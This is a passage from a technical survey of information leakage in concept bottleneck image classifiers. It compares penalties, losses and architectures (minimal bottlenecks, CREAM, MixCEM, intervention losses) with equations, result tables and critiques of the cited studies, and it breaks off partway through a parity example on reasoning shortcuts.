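The numerator is the encoder's distribution for one picture. The denominator is the average distribution over all pictures with the same concept value, which nobody knows exactly. Almudévar and colleagues therefore replace it with a simple distribution $q(z_j \mid c_j)$ of their own choosing. This splits the quantity into two parts:

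$$I(Z_j;X \mid C_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p(z_j \mid c_j)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j))\big]$$

The second part is never negative, so the first part is at least as large as the extra information. Pushing the first part to zero therefore pushes the extra information to zero.

In their minimal concept bottleneck model, both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The encoder's distribution has mean $f_j(x)$, and $q$ has mean $g(c_j)$, which is 3 when a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 when it is absent. The KL divergence then reduces to half the squared distance between the two means, and the training loss becomes

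$$L = L_Y + \beta \sum_j L_{C_j} + \gamma \sum_j \big(f_j(x) - g(c_j)\big)^2$$

The last term pulls the "striped belly" output of every striped bird towards 3, whatever its species or background.

The random noise in the encoder matters as much as the squared distance. If the outputs for two equally common striped species have means of 3.2 and 2.8, the noise mostly hides the difference. The variable then carries only about 0.03 bits of information about the species, and the KL term is about the same. With means of 4 and 2, the variable would carry about 0.49 bits and the KL term would be 0.72 bits. Without noise, an encoder could shrink both the gap and the penalty to almost nothing and still give each species its own value.

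The KL term in a GlanceNet has the same form as this penalty but uses one distribution per label, so information about the label is not penalised. Here each variable has a distribution for the true value of its own concept, so only information about that concept escapes the penalty. Encoding the colour of the sky in a variable for some other concept, to help the decoder, would increase the penalty.

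The reference distribution also provides the value to use in an intervention. In an ordinary model, the inverse of the sigmoid is infinite at 0 and 1, so Koh and colleagues used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the logits instead. Almudévar and colleagues object that this ignores how the logits are distributed and so breaks Bayes' rule. In a minimal model, the replacement value is the mean of $q$, which is 3 or −3.

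### What the penalty removed

To test for extra information, the same group withheld some factors that affect the label and trained models on the remaining concepts. On MPI3D, the robot-arm pictures, the label was the object's shape and the withheld factor was its horizontal position. On 3dshapes, the withheld factors were the colours of the floor and walls. For CIFAR-10, they kept 64 of 143 attributes suggested by a language model. They kept 12 of 27 groups of attributes for CUB and 20 of 85 attributes for AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They then trained classifiers to estimate how much of each withheld factor's entropy the learned variables explain beyond what the true concepts explain.

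The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with a minimal one at the highest of three penalty weights. The last column gives the accuracy of an autoregressive model that passes on only 0s and 1s.

| Dataset | Withheld information, ordinary | Withheld information, minimal | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, minimal | Label accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
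| 3dshapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% | 89.9% |

The penalty removes all the extra information on the two artificial datasets but hardly any on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that full removal is difficult on varied data and suggest that it depends on the capacity of the encoder, which had only two convolutional layers for CIFAR-10. The figures for CUB and AwA2 are probably low because there was little extra information to find. If a dozen groups of attributes nearly identify the species, they also nearly determine its other attributes.

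Ordinary bottlenecks also stored information that was useless for predicting the label. Their variables explained 7.4% of the entropy of the object's vertical position on MPI3D and 20.6% of the entropy of the orientation on 3dshapes. The penalty reduced both to zero at every weight tested. This is the clearest result in the paper, because no other term in the loss opposed the penalty on this information.

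Information that does help predict the label is harder to remove. With the lowest penalty weight on 3dshapes, the withheld-information score fell to 2.5%, yet the model still predicted every shape correctly, when the concepts allow only about 30% accuracy. The variables must therefore have contained a lot of information about shape, which the score does not capture because it measures only information about the colours of the floor and walls. Tripling the weight brought accuracy down to 32.2%.

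Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy should not count against the method, because a model that uses only the concepts has to make mistakes when the concepts don't determine the label. The results on the artificial datasets support this, since the minimal model's accuracy is almost the same as the hard model's. On CUB and AwA2, its accuracy is one or two points lower than the hard model's, and its concept accuracy is about half a point lower than the ordinary model's, so the strongest penalty may have removed some legitimate information too on these datasets.

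Replacing many predicted concepts with true ones sometimes made the ordinary bottleneck perform worse. The minimal models did best at low and medium weights, particularly when some concepts were left uncorrected. On AwA2, where no model leaked much, all the methods responded to interventions in nearly the same way.

### Penalising all information about the picture

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, apply a less selective penalty. They start from the information bottleneck, a principle for finding a representation that predicts a target while keeping as little as possible of the input. If $R$ is the layer before the concepts and $\hat{C}$ is the learned concepts, training aims to maximise

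$$I(R;\hat{C}) + I(\hat{C};Y) - \beta\,I(X;\hat{C})$$

The last term charges for everything the concepts contain about the picture, including what they are supposed to contain:

$$I(X;\hat{C}) = I(C;\hat{C}) + I(X;\hat{C} \mid C)$$

The first part on the right is information about the true concepts, and only the second is extra. A further difficulty is that, on paper, the objective discourages storing the colour of the sky but can reward leaked label information. If the variables pick up one additional bit that helps to predict the species, the label term rises by 1 and the penalty rises by $\beta$, which is 0.5 in the main experiments, so the objective still increases.

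Galliamov and colleagues nevertheless report less leakage in every kind of model they tried on CUB. They measure leakage with the two impurity scores, OIS for extra information within single concept variables and NIS for information spread across several. The figures below are multiplied by 100 and come from the version of the penalty that uses a bound instead of estimating $I(X;\hat{C})$ directly. The direct version gave similar results.

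| Model on CUB | OIS without penalty | OIS with penalty | NIS without penalty | NIS with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 4.69 | 2.01 | 66.3 | 62.3 |
| Hard, joint | 4.31 | 2.59 | 65.0 | 60.0 |
| Hard, independent | 3.77 | 3.58 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| Autoregressive | 3.90 | 2.84 | 62.3 | 59.8 |
| Probabilistic | 4.30 | 2.43 | 64.2 | 60.3 |
| Concept embeddings trained for interventions | 8.74 | 6.15 | 75.4 | 70.0 |

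The reduction for the hard independent model is smaller than the variation between runs, and its OIS rose slightly when a random half of the concepts was removed. The soft joint model improved the most, and its OIS also fell, from 16.29 to 13.26, when the half of the concepts that best predicted the species was removed.

The other two datasets were AwA2 and aPY, which contains photographs of 32 kinds of everyday objects and animals. The soft joint model's OIS fell from about 3.0 to 2.6 on both. These results need checking because the AwA2 scores for the unpenalised autoregressive and probabilistic models are identical to the CUB scores, and all 72 average scores for AwA2 are within 0.1 of the corresponding aPY scores. Different pictures and concepts would rarely produce such similar scores, especially when repeated runs of one model often vary by more than 1, so the CUB results are safer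 evidence.

It's also unclear whether the penalty caused the improvement. Galliamov and colleagues' estimate of $I(X;\hat{C})$ for the soft joint model on CUB was higher with the penalty than without it. They explain that the ordinary model compresses too much and discards useful features, while theirs first learns what matters and then removes the rest. That may be right, but a penalty that raises the quantity it penalises has not worked as the theory describes. The penalised models also add random noise to the concept logits, which the ordinary ones don't. Noise alone can hide small differences, as the minimal models showed. Training with the noise but with $\beta = 0$ would separate the two explanations. The closest test they report compares six values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9. Label accuracy on CUB changed by less than one point, and they call the comparison inconclusive.

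Unlike the minimal models, these models became better at predicting labels. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% for the soft joint model on CUB and from 79.7% to 85.0% on aPY, and barely changed on AwA2. Part of the CUB gain may come from short training. After 1,000 epochs instead of 100, the ordinary model reached 79.5% and the penalised ones 80.6% and 81.0%. Galliamov and colleagues measured leakage with half the concepts missing but did not report label accuracy in that setting, so their results don't show how the penalty affects it. Interventions also became more effective on CUB, where average accuracy over a series of corrections rose from 54.4% to 65.6%.

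### Training on the leakage score

A third option is to put a leakage score directly into the loss. Moreau and colleagues do this with CTL in a model that classifies news articles from a picture and a short text. The usual estimates sort values into bins, which gives training nothing to work with, because a small change in an output usually leaves it in the same bin. They replace the bins with kernel density estimates, which place a small bell curve around each observed value and add the curves together. Over $N$ examples, the estimated information between a concept variable and the label is

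$$\hat{I}(\hat{c};y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\hat{p}(\hat{c}_i \mid y_i)}{\hat{p}(\hat{c}_i)}$$

where the numerator uses only examples with the same label. If the outputs for sports articles cluster in one place and those for food articles in another, the ratio is high. The loss for each concept is the squared difference from what the true concept carries:

$$L_{\text{leak}} = \left[\frac{\hat{I}(\hat{c};y) - \hat{I}(c;y)}{H(y)}\right]^2$$

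CTL ignores variables that carry too little information about the label, but the squared loss also penalises them. Its weight starts at zero and rises during training so that the loss doesn't disturb the early learning of the concepts.

On a news dataset with four categories and 195 concepts, adding the loss cut CTL from 0.279 to 0.075. Label accuracy went from 98.18% to 97.97%, and the average concept error fell slightly. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the loss doesn't target it. The change is visible in the outputs for one concept, "athletic performance". Early in training, they differed clearly between articles about technology, music and food, none of which should involve much athletic performance. Later, they were nearly the same for all three topics.

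Moreau and colleagues also replaced the linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns a curve for each concept's effect on each label. This lowered CTL from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error, as one would expect if an inflexible label predictor causes leakage. With both changes, the model had a CTL of 0.005 on the news data. Independent training, without any leakage loss, gave a CTL of 0.027 on the same data and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

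They state that their model leaks far less than its competitors on every dataset, but their figures include an exception. On a 15-species version of CUB, with the larger of two encoders, their model leaked more than the independent model (a CTL of 0.045 against 0.025), though it was much more accurate (85.3% against 72.3%).

A low CTL score is weaker evidence of low leakage when the model was trained to reduce that score. CTL also misses information that two variables carry only jointly. Interventions provide a more independent check, and the model trained on CTL does well on them. On the news data, it was the only one of four models whose accuracy kept improving as more concepts were corrected.

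### Restricting what the label predictor can read

The remaining remedies limit what reaches the label predictor without changing the encoder's outputs. Hard concepts do this by rounding, which works better with the autoregressive encoder of Havasi and colleagues. For the blurred animal with either fur or scales, the encoder can predict fur first and then give scales a probability near zero. The hard values are then consistent with each other, and the label predictor no longer needs the soft values to indicate that only one of the two applies.

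Almudévar and colleagues object that rounding removes leaked information from the prediction but leaves it in the unrounded variables. On MPI3D, the unrounded variables of an autoregressive model explained 28.2% of the entropy of the withheld position, the same as those of an ordinary bottleneck. This matters if someone inspects or reuses those variables, but less for a user who sees only the 0s and 1s, since the label predictor receives only these.

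Kalampalikis and colleagues limit the connections instead. In their model, CREAM, a designer specifies which concepts may affect which labels, and the network sets all other connections to zero. If $A_{ij}$ is 1 for an allowed connection and 0 otherwise, the score for label $j$ in the simplest case is

$$s_j = b_j + \sum_i A_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,\hat{c}_i$$

They tested it on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, using eight concepts such as "clothes", "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so the concepts don't distinguish them, and predictions from the true concept values can reach only 60% accuracy. In the designer's graph, these three labels can depend only on "tops".

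| Connections specified | Label accuracy | Surplus over the true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Between concepts only | 90.3% | 30.3 points |
| Between concepts only, with exclusive concepts competing | 67.6% | 7.6 points |
| From concepts to labels only | 57.3% | 0 |
| Both | 57.4% | 0 |

The second row uses a softmax, which forces the probabilities of mutually exclusive concepts to sum to 1. This removed much of the surplus, but only the concept-to-label connections removed all of it. Without them, the model could use an irrelevant variable such as "shoes" to distinguish a shirt from a T-shirt.

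Leakage is still possible under this restriction. A "tops" output of 0.9 for T-shirts, 0.8 for pullovers and 0.7 for shirts would let even a linear predictor separate all three. The trained models evidently didn't learn such a code, or didn't learn a useful one. The zeros in the table show only that accuracy stayed below 60%. The variables could contain extra information that the label predictor isn't connected to, which CREAM doesn't measure.

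When concepts are missing, CREAM is again much less accurate than an ordinary bottleneck, which reaches 91.2% on this task against CREAM's 57.1%. When Kalampalikis and colleagues completed the set by adding three concepts about seasons, the gap disappeared (92.0% against 92.3%). For incomplete sets they offer a side channel, which raises CREAM's accuracy to 92.4%. They switch the whole channel off at random during training to stop the model from relying on it too much. The extra information then has its own path, but a user can't read that part of the explanation.

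In the same comparison, an autoregressive model also took 14 times as long to train on CUB as an ordinary bottleneck, and it reached 67.0% accuracy against the bottleneck's 73.8%. CREAM took 2.4 times as long as the bottleneck and reached 71.1% without its side channel.

### Dependence on labels and estimates

The penalty in a minimal model requires a concept label for every picture it applies to, and that label serves as the definition of the concept. Because of the majority vote in CUB, the penalty pulls the "black wings" output to 3 even for a crow whose wings are hidden behind a branch. A model could therefore satisfy the penalty completely with a variable that detects species known to have black wings.

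Automatic concept labels cause a similar problem. Moreau and colleagues label the news data by measuring how close each article and picture is to the name of a concept in a pretrained model's vector space. Their loss permits as much label information as these similarity scores contain, which may be more than the concept itself justifies. CREAM depends on human knowledge of which concepts should affect which labels.

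Mutual information is also hard to estimate during training. The minimal model avoids this problem by using an upper bound, so a low penalty guarantees little extra information relative to the labels, at least on the training data. The other two methods use estimates, which don't give this guarantee. Galliamov and colleagues estimate $I(X;\hat{C})$ from 64 samples at a time and assume that the logits are normally distributed. Their bound-based version was initially unstable in training, with 60.8% label accuracy on CUB. Accuracy reached 72.6% only after they stopped the entropy term from updating the encoder.

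Kernel density estimates need several examples of each label. This is easy with four news categories, but a batch of 128 bird photographs drawn from all 200 species would average fewer than one per species. Moreau and colleagues used only 15 of the species to reduce computation.

With the minimal model, the designer must still choose $\gamma$, and nobody can measure information about unlabelled factors outside an experiment. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using OIS as a guide, because its ranking of the models agreed fairly well with their own score, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.90 across the five datasets. Given how much OIS varies when recomputed for the same model, it is probably better for choosing between very different values of $\gamma$ than for fine adjustments.

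## The view that some leakage is useful

Penalising extra information lowers accuracy when concepts are missing, and Almudévar and colleagues accept that loss. In a position paper for ICML 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argues instead that if the concepts leave out something the label depends on, the model should let that information leak in a controlled way.

### What a model loses without leakage

If all the concepts are visible in the picture, the picture's information about the label has two parts:

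$$I(Y;X) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;X \mid C)$$

A label predictor that receives only the true concepts can use the first part but not the second, which is zero if the concept set is complete. An animal classifier with concepts for fur and stripes but none for scales can't reliably recognise reptiles unless information about scales reaches it by another route. Espinosa Zarlenga calls any such route leakage, including a side channel. This definition is broader than one that covers only extra information in the named concepts.

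To show the loss of accuracy, he trained soft bottlenecks on CUB with different numbers of concepts. Accuracy fell as the number of concepts shrank, and it fell more for independent models, which can't learn to use leaked information. With 22 of the 112 attributes, the independent model reached only 47.6% accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, compared more kinds of model. They kept a random quarter of the concepts for CUB and a tenth for the animal photographs of AwA2. The figures are label accuracies:

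| Model | CUB, all concepts | CUB, a quarter | AwA2, all concepts | AwA2, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without concepts | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary bottleneck, joint training | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Bottleneck with a side channel | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Concept embeddings | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

The ordinary bottleneck loses 14.5 points on CUB and 11.2 on AwA2, while the two models with room for extra information lose little or nothing. Joint training also lets some information leak, which probably explains why the ordinary bottleneck does better than the independent one.

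The researchers made these concept sets incomplete by discarding labels, so the size of the loss doesn't show how incomplete real sets are. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that models with automatically generated concepts also usually perform worse than ordinary classifiers. That gap may come partly from badly estimated concepts, but it still suggests that incompleteness is common.

The argument also depends on the value judgement that a large loss of accuracy is unacceptable, even in exchange for a more interpretable model. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this a mild assumption and cites user studies to support it. Someone who wants the model mainly for its explanations could reasonably disagree.

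### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage divides each concept's representation into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that an intervention changes and a residual $R_i$ that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

$$\text{sufficiency: } I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$$

$$\text{localisation: } I(Y;\bar{C}_i \mid R_i,\hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

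Here $R$ is all the residuals together, and the subscript $-i$ means every concept except $i$. Sufficiency requires the residuals to hold all the label information that the concepts lack. (In the previous section, a sufficient variable held all the information about its own concept.) Localisation requires the changeable part to add as much information about the label as the true concept would.

Suppose "striped" is a named concept and "scaly" is a missing one, each is present with probability 1/2 independently of the other, and each of the four combinations has its own label. The label then has 2 bits of entropy, and the named concept supplies one of them. A residual that records only "scaly" satisfies both conditions. A residual that records both concepts is still sufficient, but localisation fails because "striped" adds 0 bits for a predictor that already has the residual. Zabounidis and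 colleagues found this problem in side channels, where the predictor could largely ignore the named concepts.

A representation with benign leakage cannot be minimal as a whole, because the residual is extra information by design. The conditions also cover only information about the label, so the part for "striped" could record the colour of the sky too and still meet them, if the sky had nothing to do with the label.

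### A loss with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds one term to the usual joint loss $L_{\text{joint}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{joint}} + \lambda_{\text{int}}\,L_{\text{int}}, \qquad L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the encoder's output after an intervention sets every concept to its true value, so the new term is the label loss with all concepts corrected.

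The link to sufficiency takes two steps. After the corrections, the label predictor receives the true concepts and the residual, so the lowest average loss it can reach is

$$H(Y \mid C,R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R \mid C)$$

Training can't change $H(Y \mid C)$, which depends only on the data, so the encoder can lower the loss only by putting more of the missing label information into the residual. In the example with scales, the loss can't fall below 1 bit with an empty residual, but it can reach zero once the residual records "scaly". The proof assumes a label predictor flexible enough to use all this information, and interventions that leave exactly the true concepts and a residual.

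The loss has no reconstruction term, and the model needs no decoder. Unlike a reconstruction term, this loss rewards only information that helps predict the label once the true concepts are known.

Some existing methods do something similar. Independent training of an ordinary bottleneck is the limit as $\lambda_{\text{int}}$ grows, because the label predictor then learns only from true concepts. Concept embedding models usually train with a random quarter of the concepts set to their true values, which approximates the new term. Adding the full term increased their training time by about 10%.

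The loss doesn't directly enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a corrected concept from the place where the correction appears is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. To test this, he trained a network without any concept loss. He picked 22 neurons near its output and overwrote them with the true concept values when computing $L_{\text{int}}$. Without corrections, the neurons predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, and correcting them improved label accuracy. This supports the hypothesis reasonably well, since the network received the concept values only as corrections. But models with a concept loss reach an AUC of 0.94 on the same task, so $L_{\text{int}}$ doesn't replace concept supervision.

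### Accuracy and concept rankings

The main test uses the 22-attribute version of CUB and a model with 500 unlabelled variables alongside the 22 concept variables. With $\lambda_{\text{int}} = 5$, the model predicted 73.3% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for the independent bottleneck. Their concept AUCs were almost the same, at 0.937 and 0.939 respectively. After several concept corrections, the model was also more accurate than the independent bottleneck with all its concepts corrected.

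Both label predictors are linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga could check whether they rank concepts similarly. For each species, he listed the five bottleneck variables with the largest weights. The two models' lists shared 4.31 variables on average. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, so the leaky model was about as similar to an independent model as two independent models were to each other. Without the new term, the overlap was 2.01.

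He found the same general pattern for interventions on four more concept sets, taken from CIFAR-10, AwA2, the SUN scene database, and the full list of 312 CUB attributes. With only nine AwA2 concepts, ordinary joint bottlenecks trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ were more accurate than independent ones, but their accuracy dropped during the first corrections. Each correction overwrote the number that held the leaked information, and the joint bottlenecks had no separate residual to preserve it.

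### Whether corrections still help

The first objection to leakage is that it can make interventions harmful. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that this happens only in some designs. On the incomplete CUB task, concept embedding models and models with small side channels responded to corrections about as well as the independent bottleneck, or better. Some other leaky models, including one with a large side channel, barely responded, but adding $L_{\text{int}}$ fixed this.

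This refutes the claim that leakage always prevents useful interventions. It is also compatible with Parisini and colleagues' finding that leakage scores are linked to accuracy lost after interventions, because their models stored leaked information in the numbers that an intervention replaces.

However, the two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee useful interventions. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove this with a small example in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). A named concept $C$ and a missing factor $U$ are independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and the model has to predict $Y = C + bU$. The residual stores whether $U$ differs from the predicted concept, and the label predictor combines the residual with the predicted concept to recover $U$.

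When the predicted concept is wrong, the predictor still recovers $U$, so its answer is off by only 1. Correcting the concept without changing the residual makes the predictor decode $U$ incorrectly, so its answer is off by $b$. With $b = 10$ and a wrong concept in 1% of cases, the corrections raise the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Yet localisation holds exactly, and the residual falls short of sufficiency by only 0.08 bits.

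Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that the conditions alone can't ensure useful interventions, because the result also depends on the label predictor. The predictor in this example was never trained on corrected concepts, so the theorem is stronger evidence against relying on the two conditions than against the proposed loss.

A more practical problem is that $L_{\text{int}}$ only covers the case where every concept is correct, while a real user would probably correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues tested this on CUB with 80 sets of 50 concepts, correcting them in 512 random orders. Models trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ had a slightly lower label loss after all the corrections than before any. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting value at some point.

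They propose a further term that penalises any single correction that raises the loss. If $\ell_S$ is the label loss after correcting the concepts in a set $S$, the term is

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S,\; 0)\big]$$

where training samples the set $S$ and the next concept $i$ at random. This reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage from 91.2% to 51.4%. The average worst increase in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, so most of the remaining harm was tiny. Label accuracy stayed near 78% throughout.

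The concept estimates got somewhat worse. Their mean squared error rose from 0.141 to 0.156 with $L_{\text{int}}$ and to 0.146 with both terms. In the earlier CUB test, concept AUC hardly differed between the leaky and independent models.

### Leakage under distribution shift

The second objection is that leakage may be unsafe, because leaked information may fail when test pictures differ from the training pictures, or may encourage shortcuts, where a model relies on a correlation that doesn't hold elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga considers these concerns legitimate but says shortcuts are a general weakness of neural networks, so he doesn't try to disprove either concern.

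His earlier work with Dominici and colleagues gives evidence for the objection. They tested models on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and corrected the concepts the models predicted. Once all the concepts were correct, an ordinary bottleneck was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, but a concept embedding model was still significantly less accurate on the noisy ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this effect leakage poisoning.

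This happens because a correction in a concept embedding model inserts a vector computed from the noisy picture itself. The vector carries unfamiliar information to the label predictor, and a person cannot correct that information by supplying concept values. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting "black wings" inserts a fixed number, so after enough corrections nothing from the noisy picture remains.

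Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector that is the same for every picture and adds a residual from the picture at hand:

$$c_i^{+} = \bar{c}_i^{+} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\,r_i^{+}(x)$$

The vector for "absent" has the same form. When the encoder gives the concept a probability of 0.5, the entropy $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is 1 bit and the residual disappears. At a probability of 0.9, about half the residual remains. Noisy pictures tend to make the encoder less certain, so the model relies less on leaked information when that information is least reliable. Training also includes a loss for predicting the label from the true concepts and fixed vectors alone. $L_{\text{int}}$ leaves the residual in place, so it doesn't train the model to predict the label without it.

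On clean images from the incomplete CUB task, MixCEM and the concept embedding model were both about 74.5% accurate. With noise in 5% of the pixels and no concepts corrected, accuracy fell to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the concept embedding model. MixCEM also did better in a version of CUB where the background matched the species during training but not at test time. With a quarter of the concepts, all of them corrected, it was over 10 percentage points more accurate than a concept embedding model trained specifically for interventions.

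These results suggest that designers can limit leakage poisoning without giving up the residual. But MixCEM didn't always regain its accuracy on clean pictures, and it may fail when a picture is so distorted that an expert can't identify the concept either.

They also expose a weakness in the definition of benign leakage. An intervention doesn't change the residual, so it preserves useful information on familiar pictures but also errors on unfamiliar ones. Espinosa Zarlenga's main tests of $L_{\text{int}}$ use pictures similar to the training data, so they don't show how the 500-variable side channel would perform on unfamiliar ones.

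### Leakage and gender bias

A concept bottleneck might reduce bias by hiding irrelevant details about people in a picture. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* on 20,792 ImSitu photographs of people doing 200 activities, such as frying. A language model suggested the concepts, and CLIP scored each picture on them.

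They measured bias amplification, which is how much better one can guess a person's gender from the model's predicted activities than from the true activities. To make the comparison fair, they added enough random errors to the true activities to match the model's performance. A value of zero would mean that the model adds no gender bias to what the data already contain.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
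|---|---|---|
| Classifier on CLIP features | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Concept bottleneck | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Bottleneck passing on only the highest concept values | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| The same, with a penalty on gender information | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The ordinary bottleneck barely reduced the bias, although most of its concepts have nothing to do with gender. Tong and colleagues then removed the 46 concepts that a language model rated as most gendered and retrained the label predictor, but the bias didn't fall. They suspect the bottleneck model still got gender information from the remaining concepts. The concepts most useful for identifying men included "clay" and "a mat", as well as the more obvious "a necktie".

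The evidence that leakage caused this is indirect, because Tong and colleagues did not compute a leakage score. Some concepts may be linked to gender in the pictures, as "a nurse" probably is. Passing on only the highest concept values did reduce the bias, as expected if the many small values carry hidden information. But the method in the last row also needed gender labels to train a second network to guess gender from the model's output, and it penalised the model when the guesses were right.

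This bottleneck has no separate residual and wasn't trained with $L_{\text{int}}$, so it isn't a direct test of benign leakage. But the sufficiency condition has a related problem. If gender helps predict an activity in the training data once the concepts are known, it is part of $I(Y;X \mid C)$, and a sufficient residual must contain it. The same is true of a background that happens to match the species. Espinosa Zarlenga is right that ordinary networks also rely on such correlations, but his proposed loss would reward a model for using them.

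### What the user can't read

The remaining objection is that leakage makes a model less interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this claim can't be tested because researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability. He adds that his leaky model looks much like an independent bottleneck by the usual measures, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

He argues that no model can fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. Missing concepts do prevent a full explanation of why the bird belongs to its species, but a model can still fully explain how it reached its prediction. An independent bottleneck with 22 concepts makes many mistakes, but a user can trace each one to the concept values and their weights. In the leaky model, 500 unnamed variables also contribute to the prediction.

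The similar rankings don't settle this, because a list of the five largest weights omits the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. In an example from Tong and colleagues' bottleneck, 332 concepts contributed to the correct prediction "frying". The largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove" and "a kitchen". But the smallest 307 together mattered about as much as the top eight, and removing them changed the prediction to "cooking".

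One can also define this kind of interpretability precisely enough to test it. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, replace the side channel with values that don't depend on the picture and count how often the prediction stays the same:

$$\text{SIS} = P\big(y_{\text{with side channel}} = y_{\text{without side channel}}\big)$$

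A sidechannel independence score (SIS) of 1 means that the side channel never changes the answer. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts were enough for the task. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to interventions while relying heavily on its side channel, so a good response to them doesn't answer this objection.

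They add a training penalty for disagreement between the two predictions. When the task was to judge whether a celebrity looks young, the penalty lowered a linear label predictor's accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and moved its largest weights from unnamed variables to concepts such as grey hair. On the digit task, flexible predictors could be both accurate and independent of the side channel, but linear ones could be only one or the other.

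The penalty doesn't remove that choice when the missing information matters. On the 22-attribute version of CUB, the side channel accounts for most of the 26-point advantage over the independent bottleneck. If two species share all 22 attributes, the user can read and correct every named concept and still not learn why the model predicted one species rather than the other.

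## Does reconstruction lead a model to the intended concepts?

The arguments for penalising leakage and for allowing it both assume that a variable called "red light" at least tracks red lights. This is reasonable if every picture has correct concept labels, but supporters of reconstruction hope that a decoder can partly replace those labels. Leakage scores can't be used to test the assumption. In an earlier example, all four scores were zero even though two variables had their names swapped.

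### Reasoning shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. In training, its model receives pictures and the correct action but no concept labels. It may learn to report a red light whenever there is either a red light or a pedestrian, and the car will still stop at all the right times. But if someone reuses these concepts in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive straight at pedestrians.

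In a reasoning shortcut, the model predicts the training labels as well as possible, but its concepts don't match the true ones. More pictures of the same kind won't correct the shortcut, because the model already gets every label right.

The car's model is a neuro-symbolic predictor. Its designers specify the rule that maps concepts to labels, and the network learns only the concepts. A correct rule forces the network to learn the correct concepts only if each label follows from a single combination of concepts, but "stop" follows from three: a red light alone, a pedestrian alone, or both.

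### What pictures alone can determine

Reconstruction adds a second source of information, the picture itself. But pictures alone are not enough to guarantee disentangled variables, meaning variables that each depend on a single factor behind the data. For GlanceNets, Marconato, Passerini and Teso cited a proof of this from *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello and colleagues, 2019). It shows that for two or more independent factors, there are always infinitely many sets of thoroughly mixed variables with exactly the same distribution as the factors.

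The earlier example of a rotated code showed this for normally distributed factors, and the same trick works for any independent continuous factors. Let $F$ convert each factor to its percentile and $\Phi$ do the same for a standard normal variable. For a rotation $R$, the mixed variables are

$$z' = F^{-1}\Big(\Phi\big(R\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z))\big)\Big)$$

This stretches each factor $z_j$ until it is normally distributed, rotates the resulting vector, and undoes the stretching. As before, each new variable can depend on every factor, but a decoder can reverse the steps and produce the same pictures. A particular network might still learn the right variables, but reconstructing the pictures can't guarantee it.

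### Counting solutions for three-bit parity

Labels and pictures together might still determine the concepts. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, test this on a small example by counting the solutions each kind of training allows. The true concepts are three bits, and the label is their parity, $y = g_1 \oplus g_2 \oplus g_3$, which is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1. Four patterns have even parity (000, 011, 101 and 110) and four have odd parity (001, 010, 100 and 111).

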